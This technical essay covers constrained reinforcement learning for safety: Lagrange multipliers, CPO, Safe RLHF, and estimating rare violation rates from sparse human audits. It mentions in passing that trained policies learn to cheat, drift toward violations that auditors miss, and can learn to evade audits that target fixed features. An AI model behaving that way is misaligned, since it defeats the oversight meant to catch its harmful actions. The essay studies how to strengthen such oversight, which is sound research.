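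5. A line search shortens the proposal until the estimates from the batch satisfy the constraints. This catches steps that looked acceptable only because of the straight-line approximation.

### The effect of one noisy batch on CPO

CPO discards λ after every update, so its multiplier cannot lag behind λ*. If the gain from violations doubles while the policy is at the limit, CPO's next update sets λ to the new λ* of 20, whereas dual ascent adds only about 0.3 to its old value of 10.

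The lack of memory also means that nothing averages out the noise. Take a policy exactly at the 1% limit and audit 50 of its episodes. Assume that CPO somehow knows the correct slopes and that the trust region is wide enough, so that the only error is in the measured excess. The next violation rate then depends on the audits as follows:

| Violations found in 50 audits | Chance of this result | Next rate under dual ascent | Next rate under CPO |
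|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.02% | 2% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.98% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.94% | 0%, by a recovery step |

When the audits find no violations, the measured violation rate is 1 percentage point below the limit, so CPO lets the true rate rise by that amount. When they find one violation, the measured rate is 1 point above the limit, so CPO cuts the true rate from 1% to zero. Dual ascent barely changes the multiplier in response to the same measurements.

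Real audits would make this worse, because the cost gradient b also has to be estimated from them. If none of the 50 episodes is a violation, every cost in the batch is zero, and so is b unless a cost critic trained on earlier batches contributes to it. With b at zero, the constraint has no effect on the update, and the policy takes a full step towards higher reward. For a policy at the limit, this happens in 61% of updates.

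Achiam and colleagues did not face this problem. In their humanoid task, a batch of 50,000 steps held about 50 full-length episodes, the same as the number of audits here. But each episode could add cost at every step. The limit was a discounted cost of 10 per episode, so a batch at the limit had a total discounted cost of about 500, compared with an average of half a violation in 50 audits. They also smoothed the cost by adding a learned prediction of whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, which gives a signal even in episodes without a violation.

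### CPO's worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one exact CPO update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage relative to the old policy.

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001 times ε, or about 1,400ε. At γ = 0.995, which Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about 5,600ε. If the new policy's actions raise the expected cost by 0.001 in a single state, the bound for γ = 0.99 permits a violation rate of d + 1.4, although no rate can exceed 1. Reducing the added term to 0.01 for the same ε would require a δ of about 0.0000005, some 20,000 times smaller, and training would hardly progress.

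The bound is a worst case, and CPO did far better in practice. The bound also assumes exact values for the expected cost and the advantages, so it does not account for errors from a small audit sample.

### How CPO compared with dual ascent

In Achiam and colleagues' 2017 experiments, simulated agents ran in a circle that was too wide for the safe zone, or collected apples among bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. Dual ascent, using the same trust-region steps for its policy, usually met the limit by the end but overshot or overcorrected on the way. In one task, a four-legged robot learned to run around iteration 350. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than dual ascent could follow, and the cost spiked. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but gave up a lot of reward.

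On the same robot, a fixed weight of 1 led to very high costs, and with a fixed weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

Later tests reversed the ranking of CPO and dual ascent. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for learners that must respect constraints during training. Its 18 benchmark environments place objects at random in every episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reported that CPO did poorly there compared with PPO and a trust-region method that both used adaptive multipliers. The paper described the result as surprising, and Achiam had been CPO's lead author. Random layouts make the average cost vary more between batches, which should hurt a multiplier that retains nothing from earlier batches, but the comparison does not isolate that cause. Achiam then worked with Stooke and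 colleagues on PID control, which keeps dual ascent's running sum and adds terms for the current excess and its trend.

I think the Safety Gym result is the better guide for rare audits because it comes from more varied tasks. The evidence is still indirect, since those environments return a cost at every step.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the multiplier to language models. The reward is how helpful a response is, and the cost is how harmful it is. People have to judge both because there is no formula for either.

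Crowdworkers first label each response as safe or harmful. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers then rank two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Detailed instructions for a crime may rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another more often under this scheme (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

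The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model C. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term makes the more harmful response score higher. The other two put harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. A ranking alone would say which of two responses is worse without saying whether either is acceptable, and a constraint needs that zero point. When Dai and colleagues replaced this model with a plain safety classifier, training reduced harm much less.

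Ideally every response would score below zero. Dai and colleagues require only that the average satisfy E[C] + d ≤ 0, where their d is a safety margin, not a permitted violation rate. If 95% of responses score −2 and 5% score +4, the average is −1.7, so the policy can meet the limit even though one response in twenty is harmful.

The policy step uses PPO with two critics and the division by 1 + λ. For the multiplier, Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost model's scores, which gives an estimate Ĵ_C of E[C] + d. They store λ as a logarithm, which keeps it positive. The derivative of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C, so gradient ascent with step size α gives

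ln λ ← ln λ + αλĴ_C.

For small steps, the rule changes λ by about αλ²Ĵ_C, so the same excess moves λ a hundred times as far at λ = 10 as at λ = 1. A multiplier that has shrunk towards zero during a safe period recovers slowly when harm returns. Like ordinary dual ascent, the rule accumulates past excesses, and the moving average adds some delay.

### Results of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model from early 2023, and ran the procedure three times. In each round they generated responses, had them labelled, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also preferred the final model for helpfulness.

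This is a large improvement, but each round also added new prompts, labels and models, and the before-and-after figures cannot separate their effects from the multiplier's.

In a second, more direct test of the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100) and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' responses with the original model's. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier.

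Pandit and colleagues later found that a fixed penalty beat an adaptive one, the opposite of the 2023 result. A difference between the two fixed penalties may explain the disagreement. Pandit and colleagues' penalty gives no extra reward for costs below the limit. In the 2023 experiment, a response that was already safe earned more reward for an even lower cost score, so a large weight kept pushing the model towards excessive caution. An adaptive multiplier creates the same incentive but shrinks once the average cost is low enough. The 2023 experiment also tested only seven widely spaced weights, so it could have missed the right one if that was, for example, 1.5 or 3.

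### Where Safe RLHF needs its labels

During policy training, the cost model scores every response, so each update of λ uses a full batch. The scarce human labels are used earlier, to train the cost model. An unlucky sample of labels therefore gives the cost model systematic errors rather than making λ jump from one update to the next. Those errors affect λ until someone trains a new cost model.

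Labelled examples of harmful responses were plentiful at first, because Alpaca-7B responded harmfully to about half of the evaluation prompts. At the final model's rate of 2.45%, 1,000 labelled responses would contain only about 25 harmful ones. Deliberately attacking the model helps produce more harmful responses to label, but it also changes the mix of prompts, so the share of harmful responses no longer estimates the violation rate in ordinary use.

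In the running example, 100 updates at the limit yield 5,000 audits and about 50 violations. A cost model would have to learn what a violation looks like from those 50 cases. The third-round cost model in Safe RLHF classified 85.9% of test responses correctly, so its error rate was about 14 times the 1% violation rate in the example.

### Primal-dual preference optimisation

These designs date from 2017 to 2023, and later work builds on them. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's trust-region problem, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also process images. Other recent work changes where the multiplier acts.

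Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, need only two trained models. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on ranked pairs of responses without a reward model. DPO relies on a known solution. If training maximises a reward r minus β times the drift from a reference model π_ref, the best policy is

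π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The policy's probabilities therefore determine the reward, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

Under a multiplier, r − λc takes the place of r. The difficulty is that people rank responses by helpfulness or by harm, and nobody ranks them by r − λc. Du and colleagues first train a model π_r on the helpfulness rankings with ordinary DPO. They then train the policy π on the harm rankings by minimising

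−log σ((β/λ)[log(π_r(y₁)/π(y₁)) − log(π_r(y₂)/π(y₂))]),

where y₁ is the more harmful response. The loss falls as π makes y₁ less likely, relative to π_r, than y₂. The size of the shift depends on λ: if the costs differ by Δc, the bracket has to equal λΔc/β. A larger multiplier therefore moves the policy further from π_r.

The method repeats this second stage for a sequence of multipliers. It can reuse the same ranked pairs each time, but they don't show how often the new policy causes harm. Someone still has to collect the policy's responses and measure their cost to tell whether it meets the limit.

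According to Du and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this repetition by finding the multiplier first and training the policy afterwards. A simple case shows how that is possible. Suppose every violation earns G more than an honest response. The formula for the best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a violation by exp((G − λ)/β), so the right multiplier is

λ = G + β ln(reference odds/odds at the limit).

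With a reference rate of 4%, a limit of 1% and β = 0.1, this gives λ = G + 0.14. The developer computes the multiplier only once, before training starts, so it depends heavily on the initial measurement. If 50 audits of the reference model find one violation instead of the expected two, the measured rate is 2%, λ is G + 0.07, and the trained policy violates in about 2% of episodes. Dual ascent would correct this error over time because it updates the multiplier during training.

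### Capped multipliers

RCPO already allowed a maximum value of λ. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that a cap leaves the constrained problem unchanged if at least one policy stays strictly below the constraint limit and the allowed range for λ is bounded and contains an optimal multiplier. Their algorithm updates the multiplier several times for each policy update and moves any value outside the range to the nearest allowed one.

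Capping the multiplier at w replaces the constraint with a rectified penalty of weight w, because the worst-case multiplier is w for a policy above the limit and 0 for a policy below it. As before, w should be larger than λ*, because if they are equal, some policies above the limit can tie with the best policy within it.

A cap on λ limits how far a run of misleading audits can raise it, but the cap can become too low without anyone noticing. In the running example, λ* is 10, so a cap of 15 is high enough. If the gain from violations doubles, λ* becomes 20, λ stops at 15, and violations stay at 1.8%. The cap also has to match the scale of the cost, which depends on whether training divides audited costs by the audit rate.

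Liu and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges if the objective is strongly concave in the quantity under the cap. The ordinary Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the theorem does not cover it unless the developer adds a curved term.

### Multipliers at inference

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents LARA, a method that freezes the base model's weights and balances reward against cost during text generation rather than training. The formula for the best policy suggests that this can work because changing λ only reweights the responses that the reference model already produces. The simplest version of the idea, which is cruder than LARA, would draw several responses and return the one with the highest r − λc.

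A developer could then change λ without retraining, and the policy's behavior would change immediately. The system needs cost information to score candidates before the user sees an answer, and an audit that takes a specialist an hour is too slow to provide it. The method therefore depends on a cost model during use as well as in training. Developers can still use audits to check that model and measure how many violations get through.

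## Estimating the violation rate from few audits

The multiplier can respond only to the violations that auditors find. Suppose they check n random episodes, and each one is a violation with probability p. The number of violations they find, k, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × p^k (1 − p)^(n − k).

The measured rate p̂ = k/n is correct on average, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The chance of finding no violations at all is (1 − p)^n. With the running example's 50 audits per update, these formulas give:

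| True violation rate | Chance that 50 audits find none | Standard deviation of p̂ | Standard deviation ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 2.8 points | 0.7 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 1.4 points | 1.4 |
| 0.25% | 88% | 0.7 points | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.45 points | 4.5 |

Even when a policy's violation rate is four times the limit, audits find no violations in 13% of updates. If the limit were 0.1% and the policy's violation rate were exactly 0.1%, dual ascent would lower λ by 0.01 in 95% of updates and raise it by at least 0.19 in the rest.

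More audits reduce this noise slowly. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the sample size that brings the standard deviation below a fraction ε of the rate:

n > (1 − p)/(pε²).

For p = 1% and ε = 10%, this is 9,900 audits, or the total from 198 updates. For a one-in-a-billion failure, it is about 10¹¹ audits. Auditing all 1,000 episodes in a batch would still leave a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because the batch is only a sample of what the policy does.

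The binomial formula also assumes that violations are independent. Language-model training often draws several responses to each prompt, and a prompt that makes cheating easy may produce several violations. If the auditors check m responses per prompt and violations on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, auditing all eight responses to each of six prompts gives about as much information as 11 independent audits. Spreading the audits over different prompts avoids the problem.

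### What clean audits rule out

If n audits find no violations, the true rate may still be well above zero. The highest rate that would give a clean result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the solution is close to

p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the rate after n clean audits.

The exact bound for 50 clean audits is 5.8%, nearly six times the limit in the running example. Certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 clean audits, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995, which is 60 updates' worth. If the developer allows one violation in the sample, certifying 1% takes 473 audits. Allowing two takes 628.

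A policy that meets the limit can still fail this test. If it violates in 0.5% of episodes, it has only a 22% chance of having no violations in 299 audits, and even at 0.1% the chance is 74%.

The 95% figure holds only if the developer fixes the number of audits in advance. A developer who watches the results during training and waits for 299 clean audits in a row will eventually see them. At a constant violation rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 audits, or 38 updates, on average.

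### Errors in the audits

So far every audit has given the right answer. Suppose instead that an audit catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share a of clean episodes. The measured rate is then on average

sp + a(1 − p),

and dual ascent settles where this equals the limit d, at

p = (d − a)/(s − a).

If an audit catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes, the formula gives p = 0 for a limit of 1%. The policy in the running example does not reach p = 0 at any finite multiplier, so the measured rate stays slightly above the limit and λ keeps growing. After 1,000 updates, λ has risen from 10 to about 31, the violation rate is 0.1%, and the reward is 0.064, about a third of the reward possible at the limit. If the audit wrongly flags 2% of clean episodes, λ rises by more than 0.1 per update on average. If it wrongly flags 0.5%, training settles, but at half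 the permitted violation rate.

Missed violations have the opposite effect. If an audit catches only half of them and never raises a false alarm, training settles at a true violation rate of 2%. The measured rate is then exactly 1%, so the developer has no reason to suspect a problem from the audit results. Training also favours the kinds of violation that auditors miss, because those carry no penalty, so s may fall over time.

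A second, independent audit of each flagged episode removes most false alarms and requires few extra audits. In the running example, a policy at the limit with a = 1% has about one flagged episode per update, so the second check adds about one audit to the 50. If the two audits make independent errors, a falls from 1% to 0.01%. However, both audits now have to catch a violation for it to count, so if each catches 90% of violations, the pair catches 81%.

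The developer can also correct the measured rate directly by computing (p̂ − a)/(s − a), but this requires an accurate value of a. If the developer assumes a is 1% when it is actually 1.2%, the corrected rate is 0.2 points too high, a fifth of the limit. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 9,900 episodes already known to be clean.

### Correcting a cost model with audits

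A cost model scores every episode, so its average has much less sampling noise than an average over 50 audits. However, any systematic error in the scores also affects the multiplier, as in Safe RLHF. For example, if the true violation rate is 1%, a model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean episodes gives an estimated rate of 1.3%.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a small set of trusted labels to measure the errors in a model's predictions and correct for them. Let c be the true cost of an episode and ĉ the model's prediction. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is

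(average of ĉ over all N episodes) + (average of c − ĉ over the n audited episodes).

The second term estimates the model's average error, so the total is right on average however bad the model is. When the auditors pick their n episodes at random from the batch of N, the variance is

Var(c)/N + (1/n − 1/N) Var(c − ĉ).

The first part is the noise that would remain after a full audit, and the second depends on how often the model's predictions differ from the audit results.

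For the model above, c − ĉ is +1 when the model misses a violation, which happens in 0.2% of episodes at p = 1%, and −1 when it raises a false alarm, which happens in about 0.5%. The variance of the estimate is 28% lower than with audits alone. If the false-alarm rate is 0.05%, the reduction is 71%, equivalent to raising the number of audits from 50 to 173. False alarms matter more than missed violations when violations are rare, because clean episodes are much more common (99 for every violation at p = 1%).

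A false-alarm rate of 1% makes the estimate 19% noisier than audits alone. Multiplying ĉ by a weight w in both terms fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight keeps the variance no higher than with labels alone. The best weight here is Cov(c, ĉ)/Var(ĉ). The table assumes a model that catches 80% of violations.

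| False-alarm rate | Variance change at w = 1 | Best w | Variance change at best w | Audits per batch for a standard deviation of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +19% | 0.44 | −33% | 299 |
| 0.5% | −28% | 0.62 | −47% | 251 |
| 0.05% | −71% | 0.94 | −71% | 141 |
| No model | 0% | – | 0% | 396 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of trusted labels in this way. According to the paper, treating predictions as trusted labels leads to samples that are too small.

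*PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight from the data, but 50 audits provide very little data for this when violations are rare. In the 60.5% of updates where the audits find no violation, the measured covariance between c and ĉ is zero, so the weight is also zero. It is better to set the weight from the audits of earlier updates. The cost model must also not be trained on the audits that correct it, because it would make unusually few errors on those episodes and the correction would be too small.

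The corrected estimate can be negative in a single update. With w = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the model flags about 13 of 1,000 episodes. In 71% of updates, its labels match all 50 audits, and the estimate is about 1.3%. If the audits reveal one false alarm, the estimate drops by 2 percentage points to −0.7%. Dual ascent can use a negative estimate, and rounding it up to zero would bias the average upwards.

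Auditors can also use the model to choose which episodes to audit. Suppose they check all 13 flagged episodes and use their remaining 37 audits on a random sample of the other 987. Each violation found in that sample then counts as 987/37, or about 27, violations. This is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides each audited result by its probability of being audited. With the same model, this reduces the variance by 69%, compared with 28% under random auditing. However, a policy can learn to evade audits that always target the same features, and each violation that the model missed adds 2.7 percentage points to the estimate if it turns up in the random sample.

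### Learning a cost model from few labels

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, developed RLSF, an early method for learning costs during training. An evaluator watches an episode, divides it into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The label does not show which step was at fault, so RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. A safe step sometimes receives the wrong label, but with enough data it should appear more often in safe segments than in unsafe ones. In principle, a model could instead predict the probability that each step is safe, multiply these probabilities over the segment, and learn by comparing the product with the label. Over a long segment, however, the product approaches zero and training becomes unstable.

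The ideal classifier marks safe steps as unsafe if they mostly occur in unsafe segments, but it never marks an unsafe step as safe, so the learned cost is at least as high as the true cost. The proof of this assumes that the labels cover every state, which a real training run cannot guarantee.

RLSF saves labels by collecting feedback only on episodes with enough states unlike those already labelled, so it makes fewer queries as the policy stops reaching new states. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) also learns a cost for each step, but does not require a known cost limit. The evaluator only accepts or rejects an episode, or its first part. The model predicts the probability that no violation has happened yet as a product of one factor per step, each at most 1. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so a step that makes a violation much more likely has a high cost. PPO-Lagrangian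 then trains the policy on these costs. TraCeS selects for labelling the episodes whose predicted total cost is most uncertain, and retrains the cost model as the policy changes.

Low and colleagues compared both methods with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that received the true cost at every step. Policies had to keep the average true cost at or below 25.

| Task | RLSF: labels, cost, reward | TraCeS: labels, cost, reward | True cost known: cost, reward |
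|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 3,244; 1.6; 41.9 | 5,830; 16.2; 43.2 | 21.5; 46.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 3,422; 2.6; 39.9 | 5,465; 19.8; 41.1 | 29.1; 41.7 |
| CarCircle1 | 7,479; 33.8; 14.3 | 4,005; 11.3; 17.4 | 23.5; 18.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 7,601; 20.2; 13.7 | 4,341; 11.9; 15.2 | 28.3; 16.2 |
| Ant | 9,036; 5.8; 2,221 | 4,657; 19.5; 2,885 | 14.4; 3,313 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,349; 0.5; 2,469 | 2,749; 22.4; 2,373 | 2.1; 3,008 |
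| Hopper | 6,690; 20.4; 1,578 | 2,993; 17.1; 1,611 | 29.1; 1,046 |
| Walker2d | 15,227; 0.3; 2,798 | 5,735; 24.1; 2,211 | 10.3; 2,682 |

TraCeS met the limit on all eight tasks and used fewer labelled episodes than RLSF on six, even though RLSF was given the limit and TraCeS wasn't. A simpler model that also wasn't given the limit used 6,000 or 12,000 labels per task and exceeded the limit on five tasks. In a small test with human labels, 100 labelled episodes per run were enough for TraCeS to violate less often than the other two methods.

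These results are encouraging, but they required as many labels as 55 to 117 updates of 50 audits each would provide. Examples of both kinds are also fairly easy to collect in these tasks because an episode's total cost can fall on either side of 25, whereas violations at a 1% rate are much scarcer.

TraCeS can also enforce a stricter limit than the developer asked for. Its target is a share of accepted episodes, 90% in the experiments. To obtain a cost that adds up over steps, it constrains the average logarithm of the predicted acceptance probability, which is never higher than the logarithm of the average. The average total cost must then be at most −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the model assigns a cost of 7, the maximum for one step, to every violating episode and zero to every clean one, the constraint permits violations in 0.105/7 = 1.5% of episodes instead of 10%. For a target of 99%, the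 permitted rate is 0.14%. Low and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation can be loose but note that it errs on the safe side.

Neither method labels a random sample, so the share of violations among its labels does not estimate p. A developer can still train the cost model on these labels and keep a separate random sample for the correction.

### Making violations more common before auditing

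Importance sampling draws episodes from a different policy, ν, that violates more often, and then reweights them. If c_i is the audited cost of episode i, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ_i c_i π(episode i)/ν(episode i).

The weights correct for the change in sampling, so the average is still p as long as ν can produce every violation that π can. Corso and colleagues show that the environment's own probabilities cancel from the ratio, leaving only the two policies' action probabilities.

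If ν raises every violation's probability by the same factor, from a total of 1% to 50%, the standard deviation from 50 audits falls from 1.4 points to 0.14. Such a policy is hard to find. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) simulated a car that has to brake when its camera system detects an obstacle. The car never crashed in 10,000 ordinary simulations. The paper's adaptive sampler produced 52 crashes in 100 simulations and estimated the crash probability at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A simpler sampler produced more crashes, 77 in 100, but its estimate was about 10⁻⁴⁸. Its crashes came from sequences of detection errors that were extremely unlikely in the system under test, so they had almost no weight in the estimate.

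Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply the idea to language models. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a modified copy of the model to make the rare event more likely. Since the event itself is too rare to learn from, the training signal is a related quantity, such as the probability of a particular word.
2. During this training, penalise the copy for moving away from the original model, and adjust the penalty to keep the weights from varying too much.
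3. Draw new responses from the copy and reweight them.

The method was tested on two small models, GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a given word or word fragment, because the true probability of such an event can be computed accurately. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of estimates, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Counting the computation for training the copy, the average gain was still more than 800-fold.

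For less rare events, the training uses more computation than it saves. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, three words in a fixed order, the method reduced the number of samples from 1,156 to 96 but used about 59 times as much computation. In that group of events, it saved computation overall only at probabilities of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ and below.

When audits are much more expensive than computation, the first of these numbers matters more. But the published algorithm also checks every training sample for the event to adjust the penalty, which took 38,400 checks per event in the main tests. With real audits, a cost model would have to do this checking. The copy must also be retrained whenever the policy changes, and an estimate within a factor of ten cannot distinguish 1% from 2%. The method is therefore better suited to testing a finished policy than to supplying the multiplier's running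 estimate.

The most serious weakness of importance sampling is that it can fail without warning. Suppose there are two kinds of violation, each with a probability of 0.5% per episode, and ν raises the first to 50% but lowers the second to 0.01%. In 99.5% of samples of 50 episodes, the second kind never appears. The estimate is then about 0.5%, half the true rate, and nothing looks wrong because all the observed violations have the same weight. In the other 0.5%, a single violation of the second kind has a weight of 50 and pushes the estimate above 100%. Yang and colleagues state that the observed weights cannot rule out this kind of gap.

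### Pooling audits from past updates

A simpler way to get more data is to combine the audits from the last K updates. With K = 10, there are 500 audits. If the true violation rate is at the limit, the standard deviation of the estimate is then 0.44 percentage points, and the chance of finding no violations falls from 60.5% to 0.7%.

The pooled rate is an average over those ten updates, so it lags the current policy by 4.5 updates on average. If the violation rate is rising by 0.1 points per update, the pooled rate is 0.45 points too low, an error as large as its standard deviation. At this rate of change, a window of about 8 updates minimises the mean squared error. If the violation rate changes ten times more slowly, the best window is about 34 updates. The developer doesn't know the rate of change in advance, and it is probably highest just after the policy learns a new way to cheat, when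 old audits are most misleading.

Dual ascent already averages over many updates, so pooling adds a further delay and helps it less than it helps CPO.

Developers can use importance weights to estimate the current policy's violation rate from old audits. They multiply each old audit's result by the ratio of the episode's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. This works well for small policy changes, but the ratio for a response is a product over all its tokens. If the log ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effective sample size for 1,000-token responses is about 90% of the number of audits, but it falls to about 8% if the standard deviation is 0.05.

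Labels stay current when they come from a model that never changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses this to set LARA's multiplier, λ. It draws a calibration set of responses from the frozen model and reweights them to predict the average cost at any λ. Since this cost never rises as λ increases, a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit. If a few audits replaced LARA's cost model and found no violations in the calibration set, the predicted cost would be zero at every λ, and the search would return λ = 0.

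### Constraining an upper bound

All these estimates can still be too low by chance. A more cautious method requires an upper confidence bound on the cost to stay below the limit, so the more uncertain the estimate is, the lower it must be.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a bound to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts for a final test. On the other prompts it trains with dual ascent, but the constraint is

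(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit.

K is larger when the training batches or the test set are smaller. After training, the method uses the held-out prompts to compute an upper bound on the average cost. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

In 30 trials with a small language model and 1,000 prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit, and every candidate passed the final test. The permitted failure probability was 10%. By the same calculation as for clean audits, 30 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on that probability, so the experiment only just supports the guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's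 responses in 55 of 100 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30, so the extra caution did not make the responses less helpful.

The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, which is also the score used in training. If the cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, the final test won't detect it either.

Replacing the scores with audits would break the bound that HC-RLHF uses. The bound is based on Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable for continuous scores from thousands of responses. But if 50 audits find no violations, the average and standard deviation are both zero, and so is the upper bound. With a 1% limit, a policy with a 4% violation rate would pass the test 13% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume normality, but certifying a 1% limit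 with it takes about 15,000 clean audits, compared with 299 for an exact binomial bound.

Even the exact bound makes training very cautious when n is small. In the running example, the bound after 50 clean audits is 5.8%. Dual ascent would then raise λ by at least 10 × (0.058 − 0.01) = 0.48 in every update, whatever the policy did. With more audits behind each bound, training settles where the average bound equals the limit:

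| Audits behind each bound | Bound if all are clean | Violation rate after settling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | none, λ grows without limit | falls towards 0 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.004% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.14 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.70% | 0.17 |

The reward at the limit is 0.20. With 300 audits, the bound is just below the limit when no audit finds a violation and well above it otherwise, so the policy has to avoid almost all violations. A confidence bound is therefore practical in this example only with about 1,000 audits or more, which requires auditing a full batch or pooling audits from 20 updates.

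*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses an exact bound for a different purpose, to certify that most of the recorded episodes a policy is trained to imitate are safe. A model ranks the episodes by safety, and an evaluator then labels 200 random episodes by whether each exceeded its cost budget. The method first tests whether the unsafe share of the top 15% of the ranking is below 25%, then tests larger and larger selections until one fails. The chance of certifying a selection that breaks the 25% limit is at most 10%.

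The method certified a selection on four of fifteen tasks and issued no certificate on the other eleven. The certificate applies to the training data and does not bound the cost of the resulting policy, although the policies met their cost budgets on twelve of the fifteen tasks.

Haroon and Fleming's limit of 25% is much looser than the 1% in the running example. With the same 10% error probability and a large dataset, certifying that at most 1% of the selection is unsafe takes at least 230 clean labels from it, so their 200 labels would not have been enough even if all had been clean.

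## Why the multiplier oscillates

During training, the multiplier λ often rises and falls repeatedly, and the violation rate swings with it. One cause is chance in the audits, since λ rises when they happen to catch a few violations and falls when they catch none for a while. But λ also swings even with exact measurements of the violation rate, because the policy and the multiplier each take time to respond to the other. The two kinds of swing can look the same on a plot, but more audits reduce only the kind caused by chance.

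### Oscillation without noise

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the delayed response for neural networks that minimise f(x) while keeping g(x) = 0. For a reinforcement learner, f is the expected reward with its sign reversed, and g is the excess J_C − d. With a single policy parameter x and continuous time, the method is

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g,

λ′ = αg.

A prime means the rate of change over training time, and ∇ means the slope in x. The first line is gradient descent on the Lagrangian. The second is dual ascent without the floor at zero. Its α, which Stooke and colleagues add to the original equations, corresponds to the step size η.

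Three steps combine the two lines into one equation:

1. Differentiate the first line over time, which gives x″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)x′ − λ′∇g. Here ∇² means curvature.
2. Replace λ′ with αg, from the second line.
3. Write A for the curvature ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The result is

x″ + Ax′ + αg∇g = 0.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The term αg∇g pulls the policy towards the limit, and A acts as friction. The multiplier provides the inertia. When the policy gets back to the limit, λ is still high from the earlier violations and keeps pushing the policy past it.

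Close to the solution, g is nearly a straight line, so let g = bx and treat A as constant. The equation becomes

x″ + Ax′ + αb²x = 0.

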